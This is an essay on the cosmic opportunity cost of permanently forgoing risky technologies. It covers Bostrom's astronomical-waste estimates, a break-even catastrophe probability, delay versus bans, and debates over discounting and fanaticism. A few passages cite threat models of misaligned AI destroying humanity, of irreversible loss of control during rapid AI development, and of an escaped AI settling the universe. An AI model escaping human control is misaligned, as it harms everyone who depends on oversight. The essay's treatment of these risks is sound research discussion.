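# The Cosmic Opportunity Cost of Permanently Forgone Technologies

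## The value a civilization could realize and how it could lose it

The cosmic opportunity cost of a permanently forgone technology is the value that a civilization can never realize because it gave that technology up. In economics, an opportunity cost is the value of what one gives up by choosing one option over another. Here, a civilization chooses between building a technology that might destroy its builders and renouncing it forever. The opportunity cost is called "cosmic" because, under certain assumptions, most of the value at stake would lie in the distant future and away from Earth.

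People debating a dangerous technology usually weigh its risks against benefits to people alive today, such as cheaper goods or better medicine. Giving up a technology indefinitely also affects everyone who comes later. If those later people could number in the trillions of trillions, and could exist only with the help of that technology, then a ban that seems to sacrifice little over a century might forfeit more value than any other decision a civilization makes. It might also forfeit almost nothing, if some other technology can do the same job. Any estimate of the loss has to start from how much value the civilization could realize.

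### Astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated the best-known estimate in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He pointed out that stars are already shining on empty space, and that an advanced civilization could have used their energy to support people living good lives. He calls the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused "astronomical waste".

He puts a number on it using only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters to which the Milky Way belongs, which he takes to hold about 10^13 stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros). Next he needs to know how much computing a civilization could do with the power of one star. His figure, 10^42 operations per second, comes from an unpublished manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury. It presupposes a planet-sized computer, which engineers would build with molecular nanotechnology, meaning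 machinery that puts molecules in chosen positions. A human brain, on the estimates Bostrom cites, does the equivalent of 10^17 operations per second or less. The rest is multiplication and division:

- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second = 10^55 operations per second
- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 operations per second for each mind = 10^38 minds running at once

If a life lasts about a century, about 10^38 potential human lives are lost in every century in which nobody has built any of this, or roughly 10^29 per second.

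Bostrom gives a second calculation, with biological people only, for readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer. If each star could support 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at a time, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives. He also mentions a much larger estimate, 10^46 lives per century, but doesn't use it because it assumes that a civilization could make productive use of all the energy now going to waste. Nobody knows of a mechanism that comes close to doing that.

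Bostrom says that the exact numbers do not matter for his purposes, only that they are huge. That is fair enough when the question is whether the future matters a great deal. It is less fair when the question is what giving up one particular technology would cost, because then the ratios between the numbers do the work. His two totals differ by a factor of 10^15, and the whole of that difference depends on digital minds and on the nanotechnology needed to build computers for them. A civilization that settled every star in the supercluster but ran no minds on computers would, on these figures, realize one part in 10^15 of what it could have had. (This assumes that digital minds have lives worth counting, which some philosophers deny.)

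The calculation also assumes that value adds up across people and does not shrink with distance in time. Bostrom thinks many views besides utilitarianism meet those conditions, at least in part. There are many objections to counting future lives this way, and some of them, if accepted, would make the estimated loss far smaller.

### How many lives are at stake

A rate of loss per century is hard to compare with a permanent loss, so the comparison needs totals, which two sources provide. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended his calculation from one supercluster to all reachable galaxies. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, separately estimated totals for a series of increasingly large futures. He describes this technical report as a working draft likely to contain errors.

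| Future | Estimate | Lives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth alone | Bostrom | 10^16 | One billion people at a time, for one billion years |
| Earth alone | Newberry | 10^14 | 11 billion lives per century, for one million years |
| Biological people in space | Bostrom | 10^32 | One star in a thousand has a planet that can hold a billion people for a billion years |
| Biological people in space | Newberry | 10^45 | Built habitats that draw on the full output of each star, in about 4 billion galaxies, for a trillion years or more |
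| Digital minds in space | Bostrom | 10^52 | Each reachable star powers 10^42 operations per second for 5 billion years |
| Digital minds in space | Newberry | 10^54 | 1% of starlight goes to minds that each use about as much power as a human brain (20 watts) |

Bostrom gives his two figures for space in years of life (10^34 and 10^54). The table converts them to lives of 100 years each, as he does for the digital case.

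Bostrom and Newberry nearly agree about digital minds but differ enormously about biological people, whom Bostrom puts on rare habitable planets and Newberry puts in artificial habitats around every star. Newberry's biological figure also appears to contain an arithmetic error. He estimates that the Sun could support 2 × 10^19 people and multiplies by the number of stars in the Milky Way, at least 10^11, to get around 10^25, but the product is about 10^30. Correcting this raises his biological total from 10^45 to about 10^50 and cuts the advantage of digital minds from a factor of a billion to about ten thousand. On Bostrom's numbers, the advantage is a factor of 10^20. The loss from renouncing digital minds while still settling space is therefore uncertain by some sixteen orders of magnitude, even before accounting for risk. Most of that uncertainty comes from how well biological people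 could use a star's energy.

The gap between Earth and everywhere else is much more robust, because even a small chance of settling space would dominate the expected number of future lives. Each figure in the table assumes that its future comes about, and a sceptic may think the larger futures very unlikely. Newberry considers a reader who gives humanity no chance of settling the Milky Way and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of filling the Solar System. He reports 10^28 expected lives in this case. Multiplying his stated inputs gives a number closer to 10^23, but even that is a billion times his estimate for a future confined to Earth.

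### Surviving without maturing

Extinction would forfeit all of this. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second ends a history that could go on for a billion years or more.

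A civilization can survive and still lose that future by failing to reach what Bostrom calls technological maturity. He defines this as having capabilities that give "a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum" that anyone could feasibly achieve. He expects a mature civilization to be able to colonize space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build computers that run copies of human brains and new kinds of superintelligent minds. Some people have proposed never building many of these technologies. A civilization counts as mature if it could develop and deploy them quickly and easily once it decided to, even if it never does. Choosing not to build a technology is therefore compatible with maturity, but losing the ability to build it may not be.

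In Bostrom's terminology, an existential catastrophe happens when intelligent life from Earth dies out too early or suffers a drastic and permanent loss of its potential for desirable development. One variety is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. This could happen through a collapse with no recovery, endless cycles of collapse and rebuilding, or a plateau, where progress levels off far below the maximum. His example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A permanent ban on a technology that maturity requires would be a deliberate plateau of this kind.

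Bostrom argues that stagnation forfeits most of the potential because mature technology gets far more value out of a given quantity of matter and energy, and makes vastly more of both available through space colonization. Staying on Earth also limits how long a civilization can last, since the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable, perhaps in about a billion years. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that descendants who move to younger or longer-lived stars could have at least a thousand times as long again. Even on Bostrom's lowest figure for settled space, which assumes biological people living on rare planets, an Earth-bound civilization would get only one part in 10^16 of the total. To make up the difference, each life on Earth would have to be 10^16 times better than a life elsewhere, and no one has suggested how it could be.

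All of this assumes that the larger future is worth having. The first two classes of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's scheme, extinction and stagnation, have purely descriptive criteria. A peaceful civilization that kept to one planet, cured its diseases and lasted a billion years would therefore count as stagnant however well its people lived. Bostrom allows that it is "on no account a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad", so classifying an outcome as one does not show that it is bad. He cites James Lenman, who thinks it matters little when humanity ends, so long as it does not end too soon. Robert Adams values the human future as a shared project or network of projects, including a juster society, the arts, the growth of knowledge and the hopes parents have for their children. Many of these could thrive in a stagnant civilization, though the open-ended pursuit of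 science would suffer. Some people also expect a large future to contain a great deal of misery. An essay from the Sentience Institute, a research organization, notes that the case for prioritizing extinction prevention depends on survival and interstellar colonization having a highly positive expected value, and lays out many arguments on whether they do. If the value were negative, a technology that opened up space would be worth renouncing even if it carried no risk of extinction.

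Bostrom's best answer is that humanity may be badly confused about what is valuable, and that a civilization unsure of its aims should protect its ability to work them out and act on them. This is a decent argument against irrevocable bans but a weaker one for expansion, because sending settlements beyond recall is also irrevocable. It does support keeping the ability to expand while postponing the decision, which is an option only if that ability can safely be left unused.

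Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Stagnation also counts as an existential catastrophe, so renouncing a technology that might kill everyone can make extinction less likely but stagnation more likely. Applying the rule therefore requires comparing the two risks, for instance by calculating the break-even probability of catastrophe, at which building the technology and renouncing it have equal expected value.

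### Delay and permanent loss

Some would say there is no real choice, because nobody can renounce a technology forever. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Permanent relinquishment is an attempt to make the conjecture false by ensuring that nobody ever develops a technology that people could have developed, while other research continues. The conjecture concerns capabilities, so giving up one machine does not refute it if another ends up doing the same thing.

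In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees the danger of world-ending inventions as a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true. But none of the past bans he reviews was fully effective. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide on and enforce the ban, and they tended to fail when the technology was cheap and many people wanted it. If that pattern continues, many attempts at permanent relinquishment would only delay the technology, and a delay forfeits far less value than a permanent loss.

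The main lesson of *Astronomical Waste* is that delaying technology loses far less value than an existential catastrophe would. Bostrom calculates that each second of delay forfeits 10^29 potential lives, but argues that this is not a reason to speed up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. If resources remain usable for at least a billion years, one per cent of that period is at least 10 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. This conclusion assumes that the goal is to maximize total well-being. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive would accept less delay, because those people die while they wait.

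Cosmology allows a more exact estimate of the loss from delay. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing the point beyond which even light sent from here could never reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region humanity can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Around 3 of these move out of reach each year, or about one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years would forfeit about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 50 million years would forfeit 1%. The loss would become serious only after a billion years, when it would reach around 20%. After about 150 billion years, every galaxy would be out of reach except the 55 or so in the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

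On these figures, a hundred-year moratorium would forfeit about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of existential catastrophe by more than about one in 50 million and created no new dangers. Very few proposals for caution would fail this test. Ord's numbers depend on the standard cosmological model, which he says is not settled science. If the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating, his limits might not apply, and delay would probably forfeit even less.

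A permanent limit on what a civilization can do can lose it more than a very long delay. The volume of space that ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so Ord finds that ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships traveling at nearly the speed of light. A civilization that waited 10 billion years before setting out would lose about 80% of the reachable galaxies, while one that left today but could never exceed a tenth of the speed of light would lose 99.9%.

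## The break-even catastrophe probability

A civilization might sensibly accept slow ships, and the resulting 99.9% loss, if the only faster engine were likely enough to kill everyone. To calculate how likely that would have to be, let V be the expected value of the future if people build a technology and no catastrophe follows. Let p be the chance that building it causes a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. Let f, the retained share, be the fraction of V that people could still expect if they gave the technology up for good.

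- Building the technology is worth (1 − p)V.
- Giving it up is worth fV.
- The two are equal when p = 1 − f.

This value of p is the break-even catastrophe probability, p*. Building has the higher expected value only when the risk is below p*. For the slow civilization, f is about 0.001, so the faster engine would be worth a risk of up to about 99.9% if nothing could replace it and value grows in proportion to the matter reached.

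The derivation and worked examples below are simple arithmetic and do not come from a published source, but others have published rules of the same form. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare welfare in a world where AI never takes over with (1 − p) times welfare in a world where a benevolent AI does, where p is the chance that the AI is misaligned and humanity dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies the rule to the life expectancy of people alive today and gets a break-even probability of 97%.

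V cancels out of the formula. A future of 10^54 lives and a future of 10^16 lives give the same p* if the retained share is the same, so the size of the future is not in itself an argument for building or banning anything. Size matters only when a technology's benefits do not grow with the future it endangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a calculation of this kind, which solves for the value of the future instead of for p. If the extinction risk is 1 in 625,000 a year, a figure derived from the predictions of people with strong forecasting records, a year of science breaks even when all later life is worth between about 19,000 and 91,000 years at today's population and living standards. With the subject experts' figure of 1 in 4,375, the range is 95 to 472 years. A billion years on Earth alone would exceed all of these thresholds, so the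 year of science would do more harm than good unless it also made the long future better or more likely, an effect that f measures.

Some technologies barely affect the long future. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined claims about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. The worry was that it might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists put the chance below 2 × 10^-8 over ten years and called the experiment safe. Kent objected that such a bound still allows for an expected 120 deaths, even counting only people alive at the time. Under the break-even rule, the experiment would justify a risk that high only if doing without it cost one part in 50 million of the value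 of the future. On Bostrom's figures for delay, that is like setting all of civilization back by twenty years, which seems a lot to claim for one collider. (The number was an upper bound and not an estimate, and the physicists also had theoretical reasons to rule the catastrophe out.)

The rule can also be used to infer how much someone values a technology from the highest risk they would accept to get it. Kent cites an interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. For someone weighing the whole future, that threshold makes sense only if forgoing the bomb would have reduced the future's value by three millionths. Compton probably did not reason this way, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

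### Estimating the retained share

The break-even probability depends on f, which can take almost any value. On Bostrom's figures for the Virgo Supercluster (10^23 biological people or 10^38 digital minds), a civilization that renounced digital minds would retain 10^-15 of the total. The break-even probability is then so close to 1 that a project with a 99.9% chance of killing everyone would still have a trillion times the expected value of renunciation.

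Suppose instead that other technologies can do nearly the same job and f is 0.95. Then p* is 5%, and a 10% risk would be too high however large the future is. This effect appears in a milder form in work on AI and economic growth. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, modelled how much existential risk people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. Houlden (2024), in an essay also titled *The AI Dilemma*, added the possibility that the economy keeps growing without advanced AI, and found that this weakens the case for accepting high risk.

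Usually nobody knows whether substitutes will work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they recover all the value and a 90% chance that they recover none. Then the expected retained share, f, is 0.1 rather than practically zero, and p* is 90%, which is still very high. To keep f at 10^-15, one would have to be sure, to about one part in 10^15, that nobody would ever find another way to get most of the value. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about what engineers will manage over the next million years.

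Doubt about how much the technology would add has a much weaker effect, because f is a ratio of expected values and not an average of ratios. Suppose there is an even chance that digital minds have no lives worth counting. The expected value of giving up the technology is 10^23 lives either way, and the expected value of building it safely is about half of 10^38, so f is 2 × 10^-15 and p* hardly moves. A civilization that gives up the technology retains everything if digital minds have no such lives, and 10^-15 of the value if they do. Averaging these two ratios would wrongly put f at about 0.5 and p* at 50%, because it gives equal weight to a case in which almost nothing is at stake.

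Even if the chance that digital minds count were only one in a billion, f would still be about a millionth, and the break-even probability p* would be 99.9999%. Readers who think such an unlikely hypothesis should not settle the question will want a way of valuing outcomes in which value does not rise in proportion to the number of lives.

A subtler mistake is to estimate V without considering which worlds survive. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to pose an existential risk in the cases where it could raise living standards the most. The same could be true of other powerful technologies. Suppose the future is worth 10 units if we give up a technology, and that the technology is equally likely to be weak or powerful. If it is weak, it is harmless and adds nothing, so the future is still worth 10. If it is powerful, it causes a catastrophe 95% of the time and otherwise makes the future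 worth 100.

Building is the worse choice here, with an expected value of 7.5 compared with 10 for not building. The overall chance of catastrophe is 47.5%, and the average prize is 55. Using that average in the formula gives an f of 0.18 and a p* of 82%, which wrongly favors building because most of the worlds that survive are ones where the technology was weak. The average value of a surviving world is only about 14.3, which gives an f of 0.7 and a p* of 30%, below the actual chance of catastrophe.

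A ban may also fail to last, even if everyone intends it to. Let r be the chance that later generations lift it, and p′ the risk of catastrophe when they build the technology. Ignoring the cost of the delay for now, the retained share becomes (1 − r)f + r(1 − p′), where f is the share if the ban holds. If a ban that holds would retain almost nothing, a 20% chance of lifting it and a later risk of 10% give a retained share of 0.18, so p* falls from nearly 100% to 82%. Any chance of reversal lowers p* as long as p′ is below the p* for a ban that holds. If p′ equals the risk of building now, the chance of reversal does not affect the choice.

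The risk therefore depends on who lifts the ban. A careful government acting on better science would face a lower risk than people who break the ban in secret, and Sandberg's review of leaky bans suggests that the second case deserves some weight. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an essay published by the effective altruism community, raises a related worry about leaving space settlement to later generations. Deferring the decision is valuable if those generations know more, but much of the expected future harm plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse choices.

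### Outcomes worse than extinction

So far a catastrophe has been worth zero. Some catastrophes could be worse than that, for instance if they filled the reachable universe with suffering. Suppose that a catastrophe is worth −bV on average. Building is then worth (1 − p)V − pbV, and setting this equal to fV gives

p* = (1 − f) / (1 + b)

If a catastrophe is as bad as success is good (b = 1), p* cannot exceed one half, even for a technology that nothing can replace.

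| Retained share (f) | p* if catastrophe is worth nothing (b = 0) | p* if it is as bad as success is good (b = 1) | p* if it is nine times as bad (b = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-15 | almost 100% | almost 50% | almost 10% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Because b is an average over all the ways a catastrophe could turn out, rare but very bad outcomes can dominate it. If 99 catastrophes in 100 end in simple extinction and the other is a hundred times as bad as success is good, b is 1 and p* halves. Someone who thinks such outcomes are possible therefore has to estimate how likely and how bad they are, and there is little to base either estimate on.

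The correction can also go the other way. The same essay points out that after human extinction, another species from Earth, extraterrestrials or an AI that escaped human control might settle the universe instead. If such successors realized 20% of V, b would be −0.2, and a technology with a retained share of 0.5 would have a p* of 62.5% instead of 50%. But these successors might do worse than humanity's descendants would, and if they did badly enough, b would be positive.

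### Never compared with later

All these thresholds compare building a technology now with never building it. That is the right comparison for a permanent ban, but it gives bad advice about whether to go ahead now, because people can often wait. Suppose they wait T years, which loses a share d of the future's value but lowers the risk from p to p′. Waiting is worth (1 − d)(1 − p′)V. Building now is worth (1 − p)V, so it is better only if p is less than

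p′ + d(1 − p′)

The acceptable risk today is therefore at most the risk that would remain after waiting, plus the share of the future's value lost to the delay. On Bostrom's figures in *Astronomical Waste*, a 1,000-year delay loses about one millionth of that value. If 1,000 years of work could reduce the risk to 5%, the highest acceptable risk today would be 5.0001%.

If nothing can replace a technology and building it today has a 50% chance of destroying everyone, building it now preserves half of V in expectation, while never building it preserves almost none. Waiting 1,000 years for the risk to fall to 5% preserves about 95%. It can therefore be worth accepting almost any risk to build a technology that would otherwise never be built, but almost no extra risk to build it sooner.

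*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example with a much shorter delay. The scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and covers the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the chance of irreversibly losing control is 75%. If a laboratory first uses all its computing power for safety research, and then follows its original schedule up to a year late, the chance falls to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to stay within its limits on risk. Suppose that never building such AI would retain a tenth of the future's value. Full speed would then preserve 25% of V, which is better than never building it, but a year's delay would preserve about 92%. The inputs are judgments, and nobody has measured how much safety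 research reduces the risk.

That last uncertainty matters because time alone does not make a technology safer. Gan separates the risk that accumulates each month an AI system is in use from the risk of each step to a stronger system. Spreading the same steps over more months leaves the risk of the steps unchanged and adds months of exposure. The later risk p′ is lower only if people use the time to learn how to make the steps safer. If they cannot, waiting gains nothing, and the right comparison is between building the technology now and never building it.

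Waiting can also do far more harm than leaving starlight unused, because a catastrophe that the technology would have prevented could strike during the delay. The share d should include that expected loss. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. If the true figure were close to that limit, 1,000 years of exposure would mean an expected loss of about one part in 870, which is more than a thousand times the loss from delay on Bostrom's figures. Human-made dangers could make the loss far larger. With a background risk of one in 1,000 a year, humanity would have a 63% chance of not surviving the wait. If the technology would have removed that risk, the acceptable risk now would rise from just over 5% to about 65%.

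A pause could also become a permanent ban. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, a permanent ban would preserve almost none of V, and the later risk is again 5%. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 of V, or about 86%, so the acceptable risk now is about 14%. Background risk or the difficulty of ending a pause is therefore a better argument for going ahead quickly than the starlight wasted by waiting.

The value of d is much larger for anyone who counts only people already alive. Bostrom's model of superintelligence assumes that, without it, these people would live another 40 years on average. At a constant death rate, about 22% of them would die during a ten-year delay. On the total view, which counts all well-being, whoever has it, the same delay would lose about one part in 100 million of the total. Bostrom treats the choice between launching now and never launching as only a starting point,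 and spends most of the paper on when to launch.

### Several technologies and shared risks

Estimating p* separately for each technology can badly mislead a civilization that is considering giving up several. Suppose that two kinds of machine can each do the other's job. Giving up either one retains 95% of the future's value, so each has a p* of 5%. Giving up both retains 1%, so the pair has a p* of 99%. If each machine carried a 6% risk of catastrophe, a regulator who judged each one on the assumption that the other would remain available might ban both and lose 99% of the future's value.

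If two technologies are useless without each other, adding their separate losses overstates the total, because giving up either one forfeits the whole benefit and giving up the other then loses nothing more. Losses from unrelated bans still accumulate. If each of twenty bans preserves 95% of the remaining value, together they preserve only about 36%. But building all twenty technologies, each with an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, would also leave about a 36% chance of survival, so neither small losses nor small risks can be safely ignored.

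The other difficulty is that a technology may protect against unrelated dangers. In principle f already covers this, since V and fV are expected values that include the chance of surviving everything else, but a comparison of how many stars or minds each future could support will miss it. Suppose that a technology adds no resources, and so looks worthless in such a comparison, but lowers background risk from one in 1,000 a year to one in 10,000. The civilization's expected lifespan rises from 1,000 years to 10,000. If value is proportional to lifespan, f is 0.1 and p* is 90%.

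In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on the level of technology and is never zero. If technology stops advancing, that chance stays the same forever, so catastrophe is certain eventually. They imagine a setback that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Yearly risk might be lower than today, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

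This is a good argument against freezing all technology at a dangerous level, but it does not show that any particular ban is a mistake. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result applies only when every technology that affects risk advances together. They accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens could reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also note that if the danger comes from developing each new technology, not from living with it afterwards, stopping can lower the total risk by preventing later experiments. Whether a ban raises or lowers background risk therefore depends on what the technology would have protected people from and what else could protect them.

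## Assumptions that raise or lower the loss

A retained share f of 10^-15 depends on several assumptions besides a vast number of unused stars. Creating a happy person must be as good as helping someone who already exists, a life in a billion years must count as much as one today, and value must keep rising in proportion to population, however large the population gets. People must be willing to accept a small chance of success if the gain is large enough. Civilization must last long enough to reach the stars and use them well, and there must be no rival that would have used them anyway. Philosophers and economists dispute all of these assumptions. Some of the disputes could move the break-even probability p* from almost 100% to almost zero, while others that seem equally serious leave it unchanged.

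### Whose lives count, and when

On a person-affecting view, unlike the total view, what matters is how a choice affects people who exist or will exist anyway. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend giving priority to the long-term future, but concede that on a person-affecting view extinction "would not be so bad" and might even be good. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) cites Narveson and Frick for the related position that creating happy people is morally neutral.

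A strict person-affecting view leaves out nearly all of the long future. Building or banning a major technology changes how people live, and therefore who has children with whom and when, so after a few centuries hardly anyone would exist in both futures. The comparison therefore includes only what the technology does for people alive now and in the next few generations. If it opens up space in 500 years and does nothing before then, f is 1 and p* is zero. If it doubles the remaining years of everyone alive, and nothing else could, f is 0.5 and p* is 50%. Bostrom's 97% for superintelligence comes from this kind of reasoning, so a person-affecting view does not always favor caution.

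Someone can count future people and still give them less weight. Economists discount future money partly because they expect later generations to be richer, so an extra pound will do less good. Pure time preference is the stronger claim that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Greaves and colleagues object that if we could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, we should clearly save the two. Others disagree, and Thorstad cites Lloyd and Mogensen as supporters of discounting future people's well-being.

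Even a low rate of pure time preference drastically reduces the value of settling distant space. On Bostrom's lowest figures, settled space would hold 10^16 times as many people as Earth. At 1% a year, discounting shrinks a benefit by a factor of 10^16 in about 3,700 years, so a fully settled universe that far in the future would count for no more than Earth's population does today. No ship could cross even the Milky Way in that time. The value of f would therefore depend almost entirely on what a technology did within the next few thousand years, and hardly at all on other galaxies.

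### When extra lives add less and less

Perhaps every life has value, but each adds less than the one before. A simple model is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in population adds the same amount of value. On Bostrom's figures for the Virgo Supercluster, a civilization has 10^23 people without digital minds and 10^38 with them. The retained share, f, is then 23/38, or about 0.61, and p* falls from almost 100% to about 39%. For a civilization that never leaves Earth, his totals of 10^16 and 10^52 lives give an f of 16/52 and a p* of 69%.

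These numbers are less solid than they look. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a plain logarithm makes extinction infinitely bad and rules out any risk at all. To get 39%, one has to pretend that a catastrophe leaves a single life and set the value of that outcome to zero. A better-behaved formula values N lives at log(1 + N/u), which really is zero when N is zero. Value then rises roughly in proportion to population while N is far below the unit u, and logarithmically once N is far above it. The choice of u largely decides the answer:

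| Unit (u) | Retained share (f) without digital minds | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 life | 0.61 | 39% |
| 10^10 lives, roughly today's world population | 0.46 | 54% |
| 10^20 lives | 0.17 | 83% |
| 10^23 lives | 0.02 | 98% |

The formula doesn't fix the unit. One candidate is the number of lives that exist whatever people choose to do, since adding N lives to M existing ones raises the logarithm by log(1 + N/M). Using the roughly 10^11 people who have lived so far gives a p* of 56%. But if galaxies beyond human reach hold 10^45 people, both of Bostrom's populations are small additions to that total, f returns to about 10^-15, and p* to almost 100%. Whether to risk building digital minds would then depend on how many people live in galaxies that humans can never reach.

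Value might also have a ceiling. If value follows the formula N/(N + K), K is the population at which it reaches half its maximum. When K is 10^20 lives, p* is 0.1%, because a population of 10^23 already brings value within a thousandth of its maximum. When K is 10^30, p* is again almost 100%. A ceiling therefore makes the loss from renunciation small only if the civilization without the technology can get near it.

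The case for a ceiling is stronger when a technology only makes people richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model, the parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and they take 1.5 as a central estimate from the literature. At that value, someone who consumes 100 times as much as the level at which life is barely worth living has 90% of the highest well-being that consumption can give. If a ban left everyone consuming that 100-fold amount, even the most productive technology imaginable would have an f of at least 0.9, and it would not be worth a risk above 10%.

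### Long odds and vast prizes

When f is 10^-15, maximizing expected value means choosing a machine that has a 99.9999% chance of killing everyone over a secure civilization of 10^23 people. Many people think that no prize could justify such a gamble. Philosophers call the willingness to take it fanaticism or recklessness, and this willingness is surprisingly hard to avoid.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night. A civilization could likewise make its own destruction almost certain by building one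 technology after another, each slightly riskier and far more productive than the last.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, and gives up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
- It is timid, and sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of getting anything.
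- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

A theory is timid if it puts a ceiling on value, assumes extreme risk aversion within standard expected utility theory, or ignores very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the drawback of timidity with a rescue that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the rescue could be changed so that, when it would have saved 1,000 people, it instead saves 10,000 with 99% probability and 999 with 1% probability. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise no one is saved. A timid theory can rank this below the original rescue, although every step seems an obvious improvement.

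They also show that timid theories make choices depend on remote and unaffected people, much as the logarithm did above. If good lives in distant galaxies bring total value near its ceiling, relieving poverty on Earth could be almost pointless. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) raises a similar objection using ancient Egypt. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism must either rank structurally identical gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability, and he concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than these alternatives. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the argument from distant events and a related argument of Wilkinson's. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egyptian argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

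Recklessness has drawbacks that are at least as serious. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one prospect is better than another, and that they imply any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any finite good. A civilization that reasoned this way would compare technologies by their chances of producing infinite value and would stop caring how many galaxies it could reach.

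Ignoring small probabilities may barely lower p*. People who disregard any chance below one in a million will refuse a gamble with a smaller chance of success than that, but their p* can still be 99.9999%. The rule matters far more for unlikely hypotheses about what has value. Someone who gives digital minds a one-in-a-billion chance of having lives that count would disregard that chance entirely, so f would be 1 and the acceptable risk would be zero. Under expected value, the same person would accept a 99.9999% risk. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether the probability falls above or below the cutoff, which is uncomfortable because nobody can estimate the probability or justify the cutoff.

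Moderate confidence in a timid theory may not settle the matter either. A popular way to handle moral uncertainty is to take expected values across moral theories. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who does this and gives any credence to recklessness must act recklessly.

### If other dangers continue

A constant chance of catastrophe has the same mathematical effect as a discount rate, even if later people matter just as much. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts with a model in which every century has value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% a century, close to several well-known estimates for this century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like the present one, while at 0.1% it is worth 999.

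These numbers are tiny compared with Bostrom's billion years on Earth. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million per century.

But background risk leaves f and p* unchanged if a technology multiplies the value of every century from the start, because the risk shrinks the futures with and without the technology by the same factor. The risk raises f when the benefits build up slowly. Thorstad also considers futures in which the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, or N² times. Suppose that a technology makes this growth possible and that a ban would hold every century at v. Dividing his formula for the constant future by his formulas for growth gives f = r for linear growth and f = r²/(2 − r) for quadratic growth.

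| Risk per century (r) | p* with linear growth | p* with quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.9998% |

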